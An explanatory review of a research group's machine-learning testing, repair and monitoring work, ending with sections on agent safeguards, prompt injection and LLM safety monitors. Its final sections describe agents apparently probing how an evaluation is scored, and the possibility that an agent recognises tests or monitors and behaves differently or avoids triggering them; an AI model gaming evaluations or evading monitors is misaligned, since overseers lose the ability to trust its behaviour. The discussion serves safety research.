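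LUNA's results suggest that internal states may contain information that uncertainty measures miss. The best uncertainty measures for Code Llama reached 0.752 on HumanEval and 0.705 on MBPP, compared with LUNA's 0.90 and 0.73. The comparison is rough because LUNA used a model about twice as large and its figures are the best of 180 settings.

The group's later risk assessment framework for code models, PtTrust (2025), also uses a model's internal states. It first learns general patterns in them from a large amount of unlabelled code, then uses a small labelled set to learn which patterns go with risky lines. This could save a good deal of labelling, which LUNA needs for every task where it looks for wrong answers.

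### Testing models that control robots

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the Pepsi can", and produces movements for a robot arm. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *VLATest*, also with Ma, built a program that generates simulated scenes for testing such models. It varies ten things:

- the type, position and orientation of the objects in the task
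- the type, position, orientation and number of other objects on the table
- the brightness of the light
- the position and orientation of the camera

The criterion for passing a test is much clearer here than for a chatbot. In the picking task, for example, the robot succeeds if it lifts the right object at least 2 centimetres for five consecutive frames.

The team tested seven models from 2022 to 2024: three versions of RT-1, RT-1-X, Octo-small, Octo-base and OpenVLA-7b. With ordinary lighting and camera settings, the models succeeded on average in 12.8% of scenes when picking up an object, 6.0% when moving one object near another, 1.2% when putting one on top of another, and 0.5% when putting one inside another. RT-1-400k was the best at picking up objects, succeeding in 34.4% of scenes.

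The models succeeded less often when the scene changed. Adding four distracting objects cut the average success rate at picking from about 17% to 8%. With objects the models had not seen in training, it fell from 12.8% to 3.3%. Wang and colleagues also repeated the 1,434 successful runs under different conditions. After changes in lighting, 61% still succeeded. After the team moved the camera by up to 5 centimetres and turned it by up to 5 degrees, only 34% did. These two tests could not detect improvement, because the team did not rerun the scenes that had failed.

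Newer models are far better at standard tasks, so the low success rates in VLATest are out of date. In 2025, Moo Jin Kim, Chelsea Finn and Percy Liang reported that an improved fine-tuning method raised OpenVLA's success rate to 97.1% on LIBERO, a different set of simulated tasks. The weakness VLATest found may have lasted longer. *LIBERO-Plus*, a later 2025 study, found that modest changes, for example to the camera angle or the robot's starting position, could reduce success from 95% to below 30%.

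### How ArchRepair repairs a network

Retraining a whole network on its failures can introduce new bugs, as *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out. In *ArchRepair* (2021), Qi, Wang and colleagues, including Ma, tried to limit the change to one block, a group of neighbouring layers.

ArchRepair first looks for suspicious neurons. Let a be the share of misclassified images on which a neuron is active, and b the share of correctly classified images on which it is active. Its suspiciousness is

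s = a / (a + b).

A neuron that is active on 60% of the mistakes and 20% of the correct answers scores 0.75. Engineers have long used this formula to find suspicious lines in ordinary programs. ArchRepair then adjusts the score using the gradient g, which measures how strongly the network's error on the failed images responds to that neuron:

ŝ = s × |g − ḡ| / max |g − ḡ|,

where ḡ is the average gradient. The block with the most neurons above a chosen threshold is the one to repair.

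In ResNet-18, an image classifier, 24 of the 50 most suspicious neurons were in block 4. Qi and colleagues tested whether this was the best block to repair by repairing each block in turn. Repairing block 4 gave the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, raising it from 85.0% to 88.3%. The suspiciousness score was less good at ranking the other blocks. Repairing block 3, which had 17 of the suspicious neurons, barely improved accuracy, while repairing block 2, which had one, raised it to 86.4%. Repairing the wrong block can also lower accuracy. In the larger ResNet-50, repairing block 1 reduced it from 85.2% to 82.1%.

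ArchRepair then redesigns the block by letting each step take input from any earlier step, through a weighted mixture of six operations, including "no connection". It alternates between adjusting the block's ordinary weights on training data and adjusting the mixture on validation data. It then keeps the operation with the largest share in each mixture and retrains the weights. The data are the original training set plus 1,000 failures from the test set.

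Qi and colleagues excluded those failures when they measured accuracy. A fair comparison has to exclude them for the original network as well, since taking 1,000 known mistakes out of 10,000 images would by itself raise a score of 85% to about 94%. They reported these results:

| Network | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after | Tiny-ImageNet before | Tiny-ImageNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.00% | 88.29% | 45.15% | 47.35% |
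| ResNet-50 | 85.17% | 89.58% | 46.27% | 47.82% |
| ResNet-101 | 85.72% | 90.38% | 46.14% | 46.73% |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.97% | 91.37% | 48.73% | 46.84% |

Most of the gain seems to come from the new design. In a preliminary experiment, adjusting only the weights of one block in ResNet-18 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.00% to 85.19%, although that experiment chose the block differently and did not train on the failures.

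ArchRepair made DenseNet-121 worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection, as did all six competing methods. The team also repaired ResNet-18 separately for 15 kinds of image damage. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on low-contrast images rose from 58.7% to 79.0%, but accuracy on images damaged by JPEG compression fell from 78.8% to 78.0%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the repairs for snow and for one type of noise lowered accuracy on the images they were meant to help with. Qi and colleagues concluded that ArchRepair does not harm robustness, which is a little too strong given these results.

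*DeepRepair* (2020), an earlier method from the group, keeps the network's design and retrains it on images styled like the ones it failed on. It too reports no loss of accuracy on clean images or on other kinds of failure. ArchRepair beat it on six of the eight combinations in the table above, and DeepRepair did slightly better on the other two, Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-101 and with DenseNet-121.

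### Counting what a repair breaks

Average accuracy can hide a lot of damage. Call an input a repair if the network got it wrong before the change and right afterwards, and a break if the reverse happened. On N test images,

change in accuracy = (repairs − breaks) / N.

The accuracy figures for ArchRepair don't show how many new errors a repair introduces. A gain of three percentage points on 10,000 images could mean that the repair fixed 300 errors and introduced none, or that it fixed 900 and introduced 600. The second result might be unacceptable to a company with a pedestrian detector, especially if many of the new errors involved children.

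*Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks*, which *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) cites, addresses how to predict both repairs and breaks. Good predictions would save time, since training and repairing one network on CIFAR-10 took Qi and colleagues about 12 hours on average. They could also help a team reject a repair that threatens an important behaviour. The team would still need to test the repaired network, because a prediction can be wrong.

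*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* offers a stronger guarantee, but only for a finite list of inputs. Given those inputs and their desired outputs, its algorithm finds the smallest change to a single layer that makes the network correct on all of them. Keeping the change small should help preserve the network's behaviour on other inputs.

### What counts as a fault?

All of these methods need someone to specify what the model should have done. ArchRepair relies on image labels, and LUNA relies on labels that mark answers as true or false. Without those labels, LUNA can only detect that something is unusual, which doesn't mean it is wrong. For example, LUNA could correctly flag a Shakespearean sentence as unusual even if the model had judged its mood correctly.

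The problem is harder inside the network, where an engineer has no written rule to check. Arcaini, Jin and Ma (2024), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning System Engineering Techniques for Practical Applications*, report a discussion among repair researchers. The participants thought that a fault in a network might be a matter of degree, with some weights further than others from their correct values. They also concluded that engineers can identify a fault in part of a network only if they have a specification for that part. ArchRepair's suspicious neurons are therefore better understood as promising places to make a change than as known faults.

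The participants concluded that network repair does not have to follow program repair. Program repair accepts only changes that break no existing test. This works well for small bugs, but they considered it too restrictive for improving a network on a complex task. The argument is reasonable, since a repair that corrects the network's output on 900 images and breaks it on two may well be worth having. But a team that allows some breaks again needs a specification to decide which ones are acceptable.

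Engineers can often state a firm rule for control tasks, such as braking when the car in front is too close. Rules for perception are harder to state. Pedestrians and cyclists look alike in many ways, and making a detector better at recognising one can make it worse at recognising the other. The participants did not think anyone could be sure in advance what accuracy a network can achieve or which trade-offs it will involve.

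The participants suggested studying what part of a trained network has learned to do, deriving a specification from that, and using it to locate faults. This could reveal a part that behaves inconsistently. But if the network has learned to ignore people in wheelchairs, the specification could include that too. Somebody would have to compare the specification with the system's purpose, which may be why they also wanted a feedback loop between repairing models and writing requirements.

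## Who has taken up the approach, and what can it contribute to AI safety?

The researchers who discussed repair in 2024 belonged to a field that hardly existed when Ma began writing about AI quality in 2018. He was one of many people who helped build it. The field's influence on research is much better documented than its influence on standards or industry. It can offer AI safety a disciplined routine of testing, monitoring and record keeping. That routine is weakest when engineers can't say what a system should do, or when the system behaves differently because someone is testing it.

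### Who built the field

Kexin Pei, Yinzhi Cao, Junfeng Yang and Suman Jana introduced neuron coverage with DeepXplore in 2017, the year before DeepGauge. Ma co-wrote a survey of the field, *Machine Learning Testing*, with Jie M. Zhang (the first author), Mark Harman and Yang Liu. Momentum Lab lists it under 2022, in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*.

Ma had a larger part in AISTA, a workshop on AI and software testing that began in 2021. ECOOP's *Workshop on AI and Software Testing/Analysis* (2021) describes its subject as both using AI to test ordinary software and applying software testing to AI. Ma edited the first proceedings with Shuai Wang and Xiaofei Xie, according to *AISTA@ISSTA 2021* (2021), an entry in dblp, an index of computer science publications. The three also chaired the 2022 session, according to the programme of ISSTA (2022), a software testing conference. That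 session was small, with a keynote on the fairness of neural networks and three talks.

He also co-chaired RAIS 2022 with Yan-Fu Li, Yinxing Xue, Shengjian Guo and Guozhu Meng. According to RAIS's *Workshop summary* (2022), the aim was to apply reliability engineering, long used in the car industry, to self-driving vehicles and other autonomous systems. One talk was about how far a vehicle's record of safe operation before an improvement can support the claim that the improved vehicle is safe. Ma's 2018 life cycle was meant to cover maintenance problems like this one.

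ICSE's *SE4ADS 2025 Program* (2025) lists Ma as an author on two papers at SE4ADS 2025, a workshop on software engineering for self-driving systems, and shows no organising role for him. One paper generates traffic conflicts to test driving software. The other examines the robustness of tools that use uncertainty to predict a car's mistakes. In the keynote, ICSE's *An Agenda for Software Engineering Research to Drive ADS Development* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum argued that researchers need detailed specifications for each driving system and should influence the design of learned components from the start. Ma had made a similar case, but by 2025 others were making it too.

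Ma organised the October 2024 meeting at Shonan, Japan, with Paolo Arcaini and Zhi Jin. Arcaini and colleagues list 25 participants, who split into four groups on requirements, testing, repair, and combining neural networks with explicit rules. The requirements group asked how to handle requirements that people notice only after a system exists, and how to reconcile what different people want from it. The testing group asked whether rerunning old tests in a simulator still makes sense once a system has learned something new.

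Some of the doubts at Shonan came from Ma's own collaborators. Xiaofei Xie, who had worked on DeepHunter, said in his talk that testing methods had found thousands of wrong predictions, and asked how meaningful these were and how they could help developers improve a model. An engineer can't tell from a long list of failures which ones matter or what caused them.

Other people were building parallel communities. ICSE's *DeepTest 2021* (2021) describes another workshop on testing machine learning, and *Message from the SE4RAI 2022 Chairs* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces one on responsible AI. By 2025, the conference had separate workshops on responsible AI engineering, requirements for AI-powered software and self-driving systems (ICSE, 2025).

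### Research, standards and industry

The group has clearly influenced research. Independent teams have used its coverage criteria and DeepHunter in experiments, though several did so to show that the criteria have serious weaknesses. This still counts as influence, since researchers rarely spend months replicating work that nobody uses, but it isn't evidence that the methods make products safer.

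Ma's influence on standards is harder to establish. A profile from Future Energy Systems, a research programme at the University of Alberta, describes him as a member of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, working on AI system engineering. Membership gave him a chance to influence standards, but the profile gives no details of his work on the committee and names no document he helped write.

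Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) has its own guideline, the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*. According to AIST's Continuum Computing Trustworthiness Research Group, it sets quality goals and development processes for products that use machine learning. The third English edition appeared in January 2023 and the fourth Japanese edition in December 2023. The group also worked on ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on AI and functional safety. AIST's short description of this work doesn't mention neuron coverage or Ma, and he is not among the group's listed members. This doesn't rule out an influence on either document, but there is no good basis for claiming one.

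At Shonan, Hironori Washizaki presented the latest edition of the IEEE Computer Society's guide to the knowledge software engineers need. It includes a new topic on the wider subject of AI and software engineering.

Ma has worked with companies. Three employees of TIER IV, a self-driving software company, co-wrote both of his SE4ADS papers (IEEE, 2025). His conference record also includes work on testing commercial mobile games and an industrial benchmark built with NVIDIA's robot simulator. According to the Future Energy Systems profile, industry worldwide has adopted many of his innovations, but the profile names no company or product. Co-writing a paper with a company's engineers does not show that the company relies on the method when it decides whether to release a product.

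Certification is even further away, since it requires an authorised body, a stated standard and a rule for deciding whether a system passes. Ma's programme has no visible certification scheme, although Momentum Lab's publications from 2021 to 2023 include benchmarks, testing tools and repair methods. An assessor could use results from such tools as evidence, but somebody else would have to decide how much is enough. A coverage score would be a poor basis for that decision because coverage predicts faults only weakly.

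### What developers of agents do now

Current practice looks rather different from the research. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects that each had at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands, editing files or visiting websites. The researchers searched each project's code, documentation, settings and tests to identify the ways an agent could act, the safeguards on those actions, the tests in place, and the paths by which ordinary steps could combine into something dangerous.

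| Kind of test found | Projects | Share of the 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or similar adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

The last row is the most worrying. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. Among the projects that Dai and colleagues considered exposed to attacks through untrusted material, 97.8% had no test for such attacks. Conventional tests still matter, because an ordinary coding error can make an agent delete the wrong file. But these tests usually check that the delete function works, and an agent may call a working delete function on an attacker's instructions.

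Safeguards were more common than adversarial tests. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on the host computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation and 103 had a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a command can affect. Credentials were less well protected. Of the 155 projects where they could leak through the agent's configuration, 99 had measures to manage secrets or remove them from logs.

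Another common risk was uneven control. In 152 projects, an agent could gain similar powers by several routes, so a safeguard on one route might not cover the others. For example, an agent might ask the user before deleting a file when it runs in a chat window, but delete the same file without asking in automatic mode. Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the thing it protects, so that the same rule applies on every route. They also recommend tests that fail when someone removes a safeguard. DeepMutation similarly plants faults to check whether tests detect them, but removing safeguards may be a more useful application of mutation testing than altering a network's weights.

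These figures count safeguards and tests visible in the code, but don't measure how well they work. A company may also have controls on its own servers that don't appear in a public project. The sample has many coding and browser agents. The researchers did not calculate how often independent reviewers agreed on the categories, but a missing test for prompt injection is fairly easy to recognise, so classification errors probably don't fully explain the low count.

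### Detecting unsafe answers before they are finished

The group's most direct work on safety is *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (2024). Xie, Song and colleagues, again including Ma, asked whether a monitor could detect a bad answer while a language model was still writing it. They defined a safe model as one that does not produce inappropriate or harmful outputs. In their experiments, such outputs were false statements, toxic text, poor translations and code that failed its tests. Many AI safety researchers would call some of these problems of quality rather than safety, so a good result on the benchmark doesn't necessarily show that a monitor can detect more serious harms.

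They began with a pilot study in which three people judged 50 outputs already known to be unsafe, each cut off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. From the first quarter, people identified about 88% of the false answers and 71% of the toxic text as unsafe, while automatic judges identified 64% and 78%. Code was much harder to judge, because it is rarely possible to tell from an unfinished program whether it will work. People identified only 8% of the faulty programs from the first quarter and 15% from the first three quarters. The pilot included no safe outputs, so it could not measure how many false alarms early detection would cause.

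The main benchmark covered eight models, seven datasets and eight methods, one of which raised alarms at random. Three of its measures compare a model with and without a monitor. If S is the average safety of the system and U its average usefulness,

safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor),

residual hazard = S(perfect monitor) − S(with monitor),

availability cost = U(without monitor) − U(with monitor).

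The results below are for Vicuna on questions that tempt models into false answers.

| Method | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Comparing repeated answers | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Average uncertainty (entropy) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Distance from known internal states | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Internal states outside a known range | 0.26 | 0.08 | 1.03 |

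Safety gain and residual hazard add up to about 0.34 in every row, which is the most any monitor could gain. The last method achieved about three quarters of that, but it raised so many alarms that its availability cost was the highest. It records the range of neuron outputs in normal use and raises an alarm when an output falls outside it, much as boundary coverage looks for outputs beyond the training range.

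A monitor can rank answers well and still miss most of the bad ones if its threshold triggers too few alarms. Average uncertainty separated true from false answers better than the range method, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.67, yet its safety gain was lower than that of random alarms. With Code Llama on MBPP, by contrast, alarms based on maximum uncertainty left a residual hazard of only 0.01, but the AUC was 0.53, close to guessing. Xie and colleagues recommended this method for code, though on MBPP it seems to have worked mainly by flagging nearly everything.

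Later work has dealt with the threshold directly. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used a second model to score an answer as it develops, and raised an alarm as soon as the score fell below a threshold λ. To choose λ, they tested it on n examples with known labels. If R is the share of safe examples that would cause a false alarm and ε is the highest acceptable rate, they chose the largest λ for which

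(n / (n + 1)) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 99 safe examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold may cause at most four false alarms among them. This keeps the expected false alarm rate within the limit if new answers come from the same distribution as the examples. A stricter version of the method keeps the rate within the limit with high probability, but it usually needs more examples.

On mathematics problems, the monitor flagged wrong solutions after about half of their steps, earlier than more complicated statistical methods, though some of those caught more errors. Its results depended heavily on the quality of the score it used. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, it detected over 90% of Mistral-7B's wrong solutions using scores from a model trained to check mathematical steps, but about half using Mistral-7B's own token probabilities. Xie's team had recommended signals like these token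 probabilities as a good compromise between performance and computation. The newer result suggests that a company with a serious safety problem should probably use a separate checker despite the extra computation.

Even a good checker needs to suit the task. A checker trained for that kind of detection caught nearly all the unsafe answers to one set of harmful requests, while a general-purpose checker caught less than 80% in conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful behaviour. Schirmer and colleagues also warn that the monitor inherits any vulnerability the checker has to deliberate attacks.

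### What if the system reacts to the test?

Quality assurance can contribute repeatable tests and monitoring to AI safety. Engineers can rerun a test after every update, compare the results, and keep a record that lets other people check a safety claim. Monitoring can catch problems that no test anticipated. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's research agent. Users reported that it was missing information that was easy to find, but the developers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad search query, a poor choice of source or a broken tool. They found the causes only after they started recording each of the agent's steps. Someone investigating a dangerous action by an agent would need a similar record.

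The approach relies on people being able to say what they want. The participants at Shonan thought some requirements can't be specified, such as that a car should drive in a human-like way that doesn't surprise pedestrians. They suggested learning an approximate specification from data, or asking a language model whether society would accept the behaviour. Both could help, but engineers would then have to test the learned specification or the language model as well as the car. In their introduction, Ma and his co-organisers accept that total correctness is impossible and propose prioritising requirements by the hazard that would result from not meeting them. This is a view about engineering priorities and doesn't imply a position on catastrophic risk.

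Engineers also usually assume that a system doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. A pedestrian detector can't investigate its own evaluation, but an agent may be able to. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that agents in a security evaluation had apparently tried to learn how it was scored. If a system behaves better in tests than in use, more tests of the same kind won't correct the error and may only measure more precisely how the system behaves when tested.

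A defender of the engineering view could reply that testing was never meant to be the only safeguard. Ma's 2018 life cycle includes maintenance, and assurance throughout a product's life means monitoring after release. James Ivers of Carnegie Mellon University made the related point at Shonan that engineers have long built trustworthy systems from parts that sometimes fail, by monitoring them and having another means of control ready. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, found this pattern in power grids, robotics, computing and communication networks. In the most credible designs, a language model proposes an action, and a separate component that engineers can verify either carries it out or blocks it.

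The reply is stronger for limits on action than for monitoring alone, because a sandbox that blocks a command works whatever the agent's reasons for trying it. An agent that can recognise a test might also recognise a monitor and avoid whatever triggers it. But limits have to cover every route to the same power, and nearly all of the 157 projects gave their agents several routes. There is also little evidence about how well assurance works after release. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on engineering agents and found limited evidence from sustained operation. Testing had received the most attention and requirements the least.

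In July 2026, Al-Refai and colleagues proposed graded assurance for agents, modelled on aviation and car safety. The more serious the consequences of a mistake, the stronger the evidence an agent would need before acting with a given degree of independence. An agent that only advises the operator of a power grid would face lighter requirements than one that can switch off a line. The grading would also consider how quickly the agent must respond, how closely people supervise it, and how well its records support an investigation.

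This would give certifiers a way to decide how much evidence is enough, which Ma's programme lacks, but it is still only a proposal. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that test results for a grid agent and a drone planner currently have no common unit of evidence. Graded levels would also be hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, because the consequences of its mistakes depend on which tools and accounts its users connect to it. A developer might have to limit those connections before anyone could assign the agent a level, and reassess the agent whenever a user added a connection.
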